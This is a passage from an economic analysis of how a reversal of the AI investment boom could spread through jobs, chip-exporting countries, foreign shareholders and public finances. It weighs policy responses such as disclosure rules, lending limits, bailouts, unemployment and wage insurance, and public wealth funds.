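The smaller figure is also closer to the common scenario. The IMF weights countries by purchasing power, which gives the United States roughly 15% of the world economy. A US output loss of 1.4% to 2.0% would by itself lower world output by 0.2% to 0.3%, and losses in Asia could easily account for the rest.

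The IMF measures losses against its main forecast, which already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The losses would be larger if measured against a boom that continued at full speed. The IMF also modelled a boom that goes well and one in which chip makers cannot keep up with demand, but it has not said which outcome is most likely.

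The scenarios agree more about the cause of a downturn than about its size. Disappointing profits would be enough to start a reversal, even if AI worked. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) notes that tougher competition could reduce AI companies' margins and trigger a correction while the productivity gains still arrived. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, adds two other possible triggers, a cyberattack and an alarming incident with an advanced model.

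The BIS is the most pessimistic. It points out that the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom all ended in falling investment and economy-wide recessions. Those recessions ranged from the mild one of 2001 to the Depression. The four cases show that a boom can end this way even when the technology is useful, but they were chosen because they ended badly, so they can't show how often booms do.

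The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test assumes a severe global recession, in which share prices fall by about 54%, to find out whether large banks could survive it. The test is sometimes mistaken for a forecast, but because the recession is an assumption, it is no evidence that an AI reversal would cause one.

### Who loses work: 2001 and 2008

Share prices alone are a poor guide to how bad a recession will be. Households just below the richest 1% lost 43% of the value of their shares after the dot-com boom and 47% after 2007. Yet American unemployment rose only from about 4% to 6% after the first crash, and from 5% to 10% after the second. The second recession was worse because house prices collapsed in 2008 and banks cut lending sharply.

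Government unemployment figures by education, a rough stand-in for earnings, show that people with less education lost more work in the recessions of both the early and late 2000s. Among adults without a high-school diploma, unemployment rose from about 6% to 9% between 2000 and 2003, and from about 7% to 15% between 2007 and 2010. Among college graduates, it rose from just under 2% to about 3%, and then from 2% to nearly 5%. But relative to its starting level, unemployment rose more among graduates in the first recession. Their rate nearly doubled, while the rate for people without a diploma rose by less than half. In the second, both rates more than doubled.

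An AI reversal would resemble the 2001 recession in its causes, because it would begin with falls in technology shares and business investment. Engineers and construction workers would lose work first, and workers such as waiters would follow some months later as people cut their spending. If credit froze, the downturn would look more like 2008, and low-paid workers would suffer the heaviest losses.

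Average figures don't show how unevenly those losses fall. If total pay drops by 1%, hardly anyone loses exactly 1%. Suppose the waiter earns $32,000 a year and spends four months out of work. He loses about $10,700, a third of his yearly pay, before any unemployment benefit. A manager who earns $200,000 and misses out on a $20,000 bonus loses nearly twice as many dollars, but only a tenth of a year's pay, and probably does not fall behind on rent. The manager may also have gained from shares during the boom, while the waiter may have gained only some extra tips.

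His loss belongs with the electricians' losses, in the workers' row and "reversal" column of the table. Adding the fall in restaurant sales would count his wages twice.

### Chip exporters

Foreign suppliers, most of them in Asia, would lose the $150 billion to $300 billion in sales of imported equipment that the American total leaves out. Asia provides about 60% of American imports of the goods that AI depends on, according to BIS. The United States and China together account for more than three-quarters of the world's net demand for imported chips and related equipment, as Kurtenbach reports, so the exporters could not easily find other customers.

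South Korea is especially exposed. Its exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网, and Japan's were up by a fifth. Aldasoro and colleagues found that five companies earned 43% of South Korea's export income in the first quarter, up from 27% two years before. The IMF expects South Korea's economy to grow 3.3% this year, thanks to foreign demand for chips, according to 后 (2026), *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%*.

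Much of the gain in exports came from higher prices, and much of the loss would come from lower ones. Suppose a country sells a million memory chips at $100 each and spends the money on a million barrels of oil at $100 each. If the chip price falls by 40%, the country can buy only 600,000 barrels with the same number of chips. Its output, measured by volume, has not changed, but the country is much poorer. Economists call the ratio of export prices to import prices the terms of trade. Aldasoro and colleagues found large terms-of-trade gains in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore. Growth figures understate these gains and would also understate the losses in a reversal.

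The example's use of oil is realistic. South Korea and Malaysia buy 60% to 70% of their oil from the Gulf, where war has disrupted supplies since February 2026, and income from chips has helped Asian exporters pay for more expensive energy. If the boom reversed before oil prices fell, they would lose that income while their energy bills were still high.

Countries that buy AI equipment, by contrast, would benefit from cheaper chips, because rising chip prices have worsened their terms of trade. Australia could both gain and lose. It imports much of its equipment, but data centres and technology factories make up more than 1% of its output, a larger share than in the United States. In October, two Australian data-centre companies postponed selling shares to the public because markets were unsettled.

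### Foreign owners of American shares

If the whole American market fell by 12%, foreign investors would lose at most $5.9 trillion, by the earlier estimate. Many of them own American shares through funds that track global stock indexes. American companies make up about 64% of one such index, according to BIS. A German saver with €10,000 in a fund tracking that index would lose about €770, even if every other market held steady.

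A weaker dollar could increase the saver's loss. In many past crises, investors bought dollars for safety, and the dollar's rise offset part of foreign holders' losses on American shares. In the IMF's AI bust scenario, 凤凰网 reports, the dollar falls instead. If it fell 10% against the euro, the saver's loss would rise to about €1,330. American exporters would gain from the weaker dollar.

Other markets would probably fall too. According to 葛, share markets in Asia's richer economies react most strongly to changes in AI share prices, while those in the euro area, Britain and most developing countries react less. Euro-area investors are therefore safer at home than abroad, where they bought many more shares in America's AI giants between 2022 and 2026. Big technology companies' euro bonds, described earlier, add to their exposure.

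If foreigners also spent 3.2 cents less for each dollar lost, they would cut their spending by up to $190 billion a year, or about 0.2% of output outside the United States. That is probably too high, because the 3.2-cent figure comes from American households, and much of the foreign-owned total belongs to institutions that don't change their spending when prices fall.

Abu Dhabi's MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund have bought stakes in American AI developers. State funds like these can normally wait out a fall in prices, but the war has cut Gulf countries' oil and gas exports, and the IMF expects Qatar's and Kuwait's economies to shrink by more than 10% in 2026, according to Xinhua. A government that needs cash may have to sell its stakes while prices are low and realise the loss. The size of each fund's AI holdings is not public, so there is no reliable estimate of this loss.

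Low-income countries that import energy have gained least from the boom, Xinhua reports, but they could still lose money when it ends. Savers in Germany will at least have had some years of rising share prices. Frightened investors move their money to safer places, which weakens poorer countries' currencies and raises their borrowing costs, according to 后. A government that refinances $1 billion at an interest rate two percentage points higher pays an extra $20 million a year.

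### What would soften the downturn

A reversal would bring down some prices. Data centres have pushed up the cost of electricity in places such as the mid-Atlantic states. AI companies' demand for chips has also led Apple, Microsoft and others to raise the prices of phones, laptops and game consoles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *America’s biggest companies are burning cash on AI. It’s risky for everyone*. If AI companies bought fewer chips, those prices could fall, and computing could get somewhat cheaper. People who kept their jobs would gain a little from this, but most of what customers saved would be lost income for chip makers and power-plant owners.

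Lower prices would also give central banks more freedom. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in the late summer, and in November investors were nearly certain that it would raise them again in December. Skipping that increase would be the easiest way for it to help. The effects on jobs and pay that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found apply when the central bank does not respond, so lower rates could offset part of the damage. In early November, IMF chief Kristalina Georgieva told central banks to allow for an AI-led slowdown while they fight inflation, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown*.

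Banks are the other main cushion. The ECB describes euro-area banks as profitable, with plenty of cash and capital, and American banks' capital is near a record high. In 2008, banks' own losses forced them to stop lending to sound customers. This time, a bank might be able to take over the restaurant chain's loan if the private-credit fund pulled out.

### Why governments have less room than in 2001

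The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. Inflation would make a cut that large difficult now. The IMF expects prices worldwide to rise 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027, and does not expect underlying inflation in the United States and the euro area to return to 2% until the middle of 2028, Xinhua reports. High oil prices account for much of the rise, and an AI bust would not end the war's closure of the Strait of Hormuz shipping route.

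Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, said in October that central banks would keep focusing on inflation unless a shock pushed prices down, according to 葛. An AI reversal could be such a shock, because it would reduce both spending and demand for chips. If electronics and energy prices fell before employment did, a central bank could cut rates without neglecting inflation. If jobs went first and oil stayed near $96 a barrel, it might hesitate for months, and workers such as waiters would feel the full effect of households spending less as their wealth fell.

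Governments could spend more instead, but many entered this period with large deficits. Excluding interest payments and the effects of the business cycle, rich countries' deficits have averaged 1.9% of output since 2022, up from 1.1% over the previous two decades, according to the BIS. Interest rates on government debt have also risen above the rate of economic growth in many countries, which makes existing debt harder to sustain.

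Each year, government debt as a share of output rises by roughly the debt ratio times the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate, plus the deficit before interest. If a government owes as much as its country produces in a year, pays 5% interest and runs a deficit before interest of 1.9% of output, its debt ratio rises by about 2.9 points a year when the economy grows 4% a year, including inflation. If a reversal cuts growth to 2%, the ratio rises by about 4.8 points, before counting any extra spending or lost tax revenue.

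Investors could ease this by buying government bonds when they sell shares, which would lower the interest rate on new debt. If that rate were 4% instead of 5%, the ratio would rise by about 3.9 points. But existing debt would get the new rate only as it came due, so the full saving would take years. Bond investors worried about inflation might also demand more interest, just as governments needed to borrow.

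## Judging government measures by who ends up paying

A government with little room to borrow has to choose whom to protect when the boom reverses. It can compare measures by asking who would pay without each one, who would pay with it, when it has to be in place, and how it changes the risks people take beforehand.

To see why the last question matters, suppose taxpayers cover $3 billion of the $4 billion that lenders lost on the $10 billion project described earlier, whose tenant left.

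The government can make that payment after the tenant leaves, but lenders may expect it. If one project in five fails, lenders expect to lose 8.9% of their money without a rescue and 2.2% with one. Over a ten-year loan, the difference is worth about 0.7 percentage points of interest a year, or $60 million a year on $9 billion of debt. Developers whose lenders expect a rescue can borrow at lower rates and build data centres that would not otherwise be worth building. Economists Cochrane and Seru argue that after the rescues of 2020 to 2023, financial markets expect bailouts in the next crisis.

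### Before a reversal

Disclosure rules mostly affect people who invest late. In the 100-share example, savers who had known what the data centre was worth would not have overpaid by $2,700. A company can't publish a value it doesn't know, but rules can require it to publish what it has promised to pay.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants the government to stop listed companies using special-purpose vehicles to keep data-centre investments off their balance sheets, or at least to investigate the terms fully. A ban would also end deals in which outside investors take real risk, as Blue Owl's did at Hyperion. Making companies publish the cap and conditions of every guarantee would do much less harm, and Meta has already published some of these terms for its Texas campus. The rule would have to take effect while investors are still buying. In a crash, they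 would mostly learn from it what they had already lost, and so much bad news at once could cause more selling.

Limits on lenders protect people who never chose the loans, such as life-insurance customers. In Bloomberg's *Barr Worries Fed Supervision Retreat May Allow Risk to Build* (2025), Barr warned that weaker supervision could let risks build up in banks, and that insurers had become vulnerable through private credit. In the summer of 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said it would in effect exempt some data-centre debt from important rules on securitisation, which turns loans into bonds that many investors can buy. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (2026) that this makes it easier to spread risky AI debt through the financial system. If they are right, part of the loss moves from the original lenders to whoever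 buys the bonds.

The European Union has tightened its rules through a directive that member states had to apply from April 2026. It limits a lending fund's assets to 175% of its investors' money if they can withdraw, and 300% if they can't. The fund in the earlier example is at 167%, so its loans could lose 60% of their value before its bank lost anything. At 300%, the bank would start losing money once the loans had lost a third. But stricter limits may make it harder for the waiter's restaurant chain to get a loan.

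Deposits from data-centre owners, which many large-load tariffs require, do well on all four questions, provided the utility collects them before it builds. They move part of the cost of abandoned lines from other customers to the developer and discourage speculative projects.

### The case against rescues

In a May 2026 report, Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argued against rescuing AI companies. He explained his reasoning in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026). Technology companies do not hold the deposits people use to pay their bills, and they do not lend small businesses money for payroll. If one fails, a bankruptcy court can sell its assets and pay its creditors. He thinks this applies to Nvidia and Alphabet as well as to OpenAI and CoreWeave.

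Scherer would spend public money further from the centre of the boom, to keep payments and ordinary lending going and to help electricity customers left paying for unused equipment. For large financial firms, he would first rely on the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which lets regulators wind up a failing firm outside the bankruptcy courts.

Scherer also warns about rescues that are hard to recognise. Law professor Cheryl Block distinguished overt rescues, such as cash and loan guarantees, from covert ones, such as looser rules or tax relief. Scherer gives the example of US airlines. After their overt rescue in 2001, regulators let struggling airlines merge, which left passengers with higher prices and worse service. He also sees the decision to open 401(k) retirement accounts to private funds as a covert rescue, because it brings in workers' savings just as existing investors are trying to leave.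 The timing is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it, because private funds had wanted access to those savings for years.

A covert rescue is easy to miss because no budget records its cost, but the term can also be applied too broadly. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply it to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would write many of the AI industry's preferred energy policies into law and help companies build data centres. Cheaper building benefits the industry, but it does not by itself cover anyone's losses. The bill would shift losses if it led utilities to build lines that data centres later abandoned, leaving other customers to pay for them.

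### The case for rescues

The best argument for a rescue is that it could protect people like the waiter, who never invested in AI but could lose his job anyway. In Bloomberg's *Private Credit Could Spark Psychological Contagion, Barr Warns* (2026), Barr described how trouble in private credit could frighten lenders in other markets and lead to a broader credit crunch. A bankruptcy court handles one company's debts and has no duty to the restaurants whose lenders have become frightened.

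The alternatives to a rescue have also worked less well than their supporters hoped. Levitin argues in *Bankruptcy's Lorelei* that bankruptcy courts cannot handle large failed financial institutions. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, regulators protected all its depositors without using the Dodd-Frank process, as American Banker's *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* points out. The deposit insurer then charged other banks for much of the cost. Scherer's plan for private credit depends partly on the Dodd-Frank process that regulators avoided in that case.

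These are good reasons to protect lending, but much weaker reasons to protect AI companies. A reversal hurts the waiter when shareholders spend less, builders lose work and lenders pull back. Rescuing a neocloud does nothing for the shareholders of other companies, and it helps builders only if the neocloud keeps building data centres that nobody needs. It helps the neocloud's lenders, but offering to refinance sound businesses such as the restaurant chain would help the waiter more directly. However, officials in a panic can pay one large debtor in a day, while reaching thousands of small companies may take months.

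### What the General Motors rescue cost

Scherer's report compares the AI companies with General Motors, which had 242,000 employees in 2008, more than Nvidia and Alphabet have together. The US Treasury invested about $49.5 billion in GM from December 2008 and sold its last shares in December 2013. The official watchdog for the rescue estimated the final loss at $11.2 billion, or about 23 cents per dollar.

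The government funded General Motors through its bankruptcy in June and July 2009. The old shareholders got nothing, and bondholders owed about $27 billion received a tenth of the new company, plus rights to buy more. Taxpayers' $11.2 billion went to those who still had a stake in the company, including workers, suppliers and creditors. That is about $46,000 per employee, though the gains spread far beyond employees.

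General Motors also received help that the $11.2 billion leaves out. The Treasury waived a rule that limits the use of past tax losses when a company changes hands, and General Motors had about $45 billion of such losses. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, they could save it up to $15.75 billion in tax. It might have used some of them without the waiver, but this less visible help may still have cost more than the $11.2 billion.

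The case supports Scherer's view on shareholders, who lost everything while the factories kept running. It gives less support to his view that ordinary bankruptcy is enough. A bankrupt company needs loans to operate during the court process, and in 2009 private lenders would not provide them. If credit froze again, a government loan to an AI company in bankruptcy could keep a useful service running without rescuing its shareholders. An empty data centre would not need such a loan, because it has no service to keep running.

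### Guarantees, purchases and interest rates

Loan guarantees are tempting to governments because they cost nothing at signing. If the government guaranteed $3 billion of the debt on each project like the one above, and one project in five failed, it would pay an average of $600 million per project. Charging each developer that much at the start would cover the expected cost, and taxpayers would lose only if more projects failed than expected. The government should charge more than that because AI projects can fail together. If it announces a guarantee only after a crash, it collects no fee from the people it rescues.

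When a government buys shares in a crash for more than they are worth, it transfers money from taxpayers to the shareholders. In the 100-share example, paying $15 for shares worth $5 cost taxpayers $600. The same applies to computing capacity. Suppose universities need a billion hours of chip time, and the rent has fallen from $2 an hour to $1. If the government pays the old rent instead of the market rate, it gives the chip owners an extra $1 billion. Chao (2026), in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, proposes public investment in AI tools for researchers, teachers and small businesses, which would cost less during a bust. Scherer worries that the Pentagon could use its budget to buy falling assets from AI companies in the name of national security. Open auctions would make that harder.

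Interest-rate cuts can't be aimed at particular people or companies. If rates fall by two percentage points, the restaurant chain saves $40,000 a year on a $2 million loan, and a retired couple with $200,000 in the bank loses $4,000 a year in interest. Lower rates also support share prices, which helps the richest households most in dollars. The central bank can cut rates immediately, but the effect on jobs takes many months. Investors who expect cuts whenever shares fall will take more risk, though less than if they expected a rescue of the companies they had invested in.

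### After a reversal

Unemployment benefits do not encourage investors to take risks, because the money goes to people who had no say in the investments. Dynan and colleagues note that American benefits usually replace about half of a worker's pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The waiter who loses $10,700 in four months would get back about $5,300. Officials also would not need to decide whether AI or the bust was responsible for his job loss, because he would qualify either way.

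But only 26% of unemployed workers had applied for benefits in 2022, according to a government survey that Chao cites. If laid-off workers applied at that rate after a reversal, benefits would replace at most 13% of their total lost pay.

Wage insurance helps people who find new jobs at lower pay. An American program for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, so a waiter whose pay fell from $32,000 to $28,000 would receive $2,000 a year. Research cited by Dynan and colleagues found that eligible workers had higher employment and earnings in the short run. The program stopped accepting people who lost their jobs after June 2022, so Congress would have to revive it and extend it to jobs lost for other reasons. Dynan and colleagues suggest a law that starts this kind of help automatically when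 unemployment stays above a set level, because help for workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports came too late.

Bankruptcy law is used after a crash, but Congress has to change it beforehand. Scherer points to "speed bankruptcy", in which shareholders lose their shares overnight and bondholders become the new owners. Joseph Stiglitz and other economists support the idea. If a company with $2 billion of junior debt and $7 billion of senior debt were now worth $8 billion, the junior lenders would swap their debt for shares worth $1 billion, and taxpayers would pay nothing. If the company were worth only $5 billion, some senior lenders would have to take shares too. Knowing this in advance, lenders would charge risky companies more. Such a restructuring could cause panic among other bondholders. According to American Banker, that is why Swiss authorities did not carry one out at Credit Suisse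 in 2023.

Tax relief for losses mostly helps people who gained from the boom. An American investor can deduct losses on shares from profits on other shares, but can deduct only $3,000 a year from other income. Losses inside a 401(k) are not deductible, so the nurse gets no tax relief for her $6,000 loss. A founder who loses $10 million on one company and makes $10 million on another saves $2 million in tax at the 20% federal rate.

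Companies can normally deduct losses only from future profits. In 2020 Congress temporarily let them deduct losses from the previous five years' profits and claim refunds. If it did so again, a chip maker that had paid tax on large profits and then lost $10 billion could claim $2.1 billion, while a neocloud that had never made a taxable profit would get nothing. A government that takes 21% of a company's profits might reasonably bear 21% of its losses, but such refunds are a poor way to help the people a bust hurts most.

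### Sharing the gains while they last

Dynan and colleagues describe several ways to share AI's gains more widely. The government could raise existing taxes on profits, investment income and inheritances, or tax wealth, consumption or computing itself. In their most extreme scenario, all the extra income from AI goes to rich owners of capital, and federal debt after thirty years is lower by 49% of national output. If rich people received the same income partly as wages, debt would be lower by 94% of national output, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. Higher taxes on capital would discourage some investment and push some capital abroad.

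A public wealth fund would own shares on behalf of citizens, collectively or in individual accounts. The government could borrow to buy the shares, or ask AI companies to pay a one-off tax in shares. Dynan and colleagues describe a debt-financed fund as a leveraged bet, meaning that the debt magnifies its gains and losses.

Suppose the government wants to share $100 billion when AI shares are near their peak. The table leaves out dividends and interest. For the tax on share sales, it assumes that investors paid half the current price and sell the same number of shares whatever happens next.

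| Method | If AI shares then rise 40% | If AI shares then fall 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Cash tax collected at the peak | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Tax on later share sales, worth $100 billion at peak prices | $180 billion | $20 billion |
| Fund that receives $100 billion of shares as tax | $140 billion | $60 billion |
| Fund that borrows $100 billion to buy shares | $40 billion gain | $40 billion loss |

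The fund that borrows is in the same position as the savers who bought from early investors. It loses about $118 for each of roughly 340 million Americans and also owes $5 billion a year in interest, at a rate of 5%. Buying a little every month would reduce the loss, as it did for the worker in the earlier example, who lost 17% instead of 40%. The fund that receives shares as tax still has $60 billion and no debt, but existing shareholders, including retirement savers, paid for those shares.

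Norway's public shares in losses through its sovereign wealth fund, which owned about 1.3% of Nvidia in 2025. If the fund still held that stake in the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's $2.6 trillion fall cost it about $34 billion on paper, or $6,000 for each Norwegian, before the rebound. The fund had bought its shares over many years, so they were probably still worth much more than it paid.

One idea in Dynan and colleagues' paper is to start buying stocks automatically once capital's share of income passes a set level. Timing is also a problem here, because that share would probably be highest late in a boom, when stocks are expensive. Public ownership can change risk-taking too, because a government that owns part of a company has a reason to rescue it.

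How a crash affects direct payments depends on what funds them. The $100 billion of cash tax would give each American about $294, and nobody would have to pay it back after a crash. Alaska instead pays residents from the returns on a fund built with oil money. A $100 billion AI fund that paid out 5% of its value a year would give each American about $15 before a 40% fall and $9 after it. A universal basic income would be far larger, and Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

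### What governments have decided

In late 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal backstop for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the idea after a public backlash. White House adviser David Sacks also backtracked after a post that Scherer read as a similar hint. No such guarantee existed by early December 2026.

The government has also taken on some risk through investments and loans. In August 2025 it agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chip maker Intel for about a tenth of the company, mostly using grants it had already awarded. It lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that is contracted to supply Microsoft. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* describes investments, tax credits and faster government adoption of AI as a bailout that has already begun. Much of this is better described as support for the boom, because the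 companies were not failing when they received it, but taxpayers could still lose money on it in a reversal.

The permitting bill passed the Senate in mid-November and was before the House on 25 November. On 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. If they do, victims of a hack will bear some of the cost that the responsible company would otherwise have paid, and developers will have less reason to prevent hacks.

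Critics want governments to decide on rescues before a crash. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances. Such a promise would discourage risky lending if lenders believed it, but the 2023 bank rescues suggest they might not. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* proposes turning failed institutions that the financial system depends on into public utilities, which would at least give officials an alternative to rescuing them.

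A public wealth fund remains a proposal. *AI Billionaires Want You to Save Them When They Need a Bailout* (Hightower, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has pushed for one and that President Trump has praised the idea of letting the public buy into technology booms. A campaign letter, The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, says OpenAI has also offered the government a stake in the company. Such an offer's cost to the public would depend on whether the shares were a gift, a tax payment or a purchase, and at what price.

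Other governments have acted mainly on lending and electricity. The EU has set borrowing limits, and Ireland's energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new data centres must provide power generation or storage to match their demand. That month, the Bank of England began studying how private-credit and private-equity firms would behave in a severe downturn, though the study does not limit what those firms can lend.
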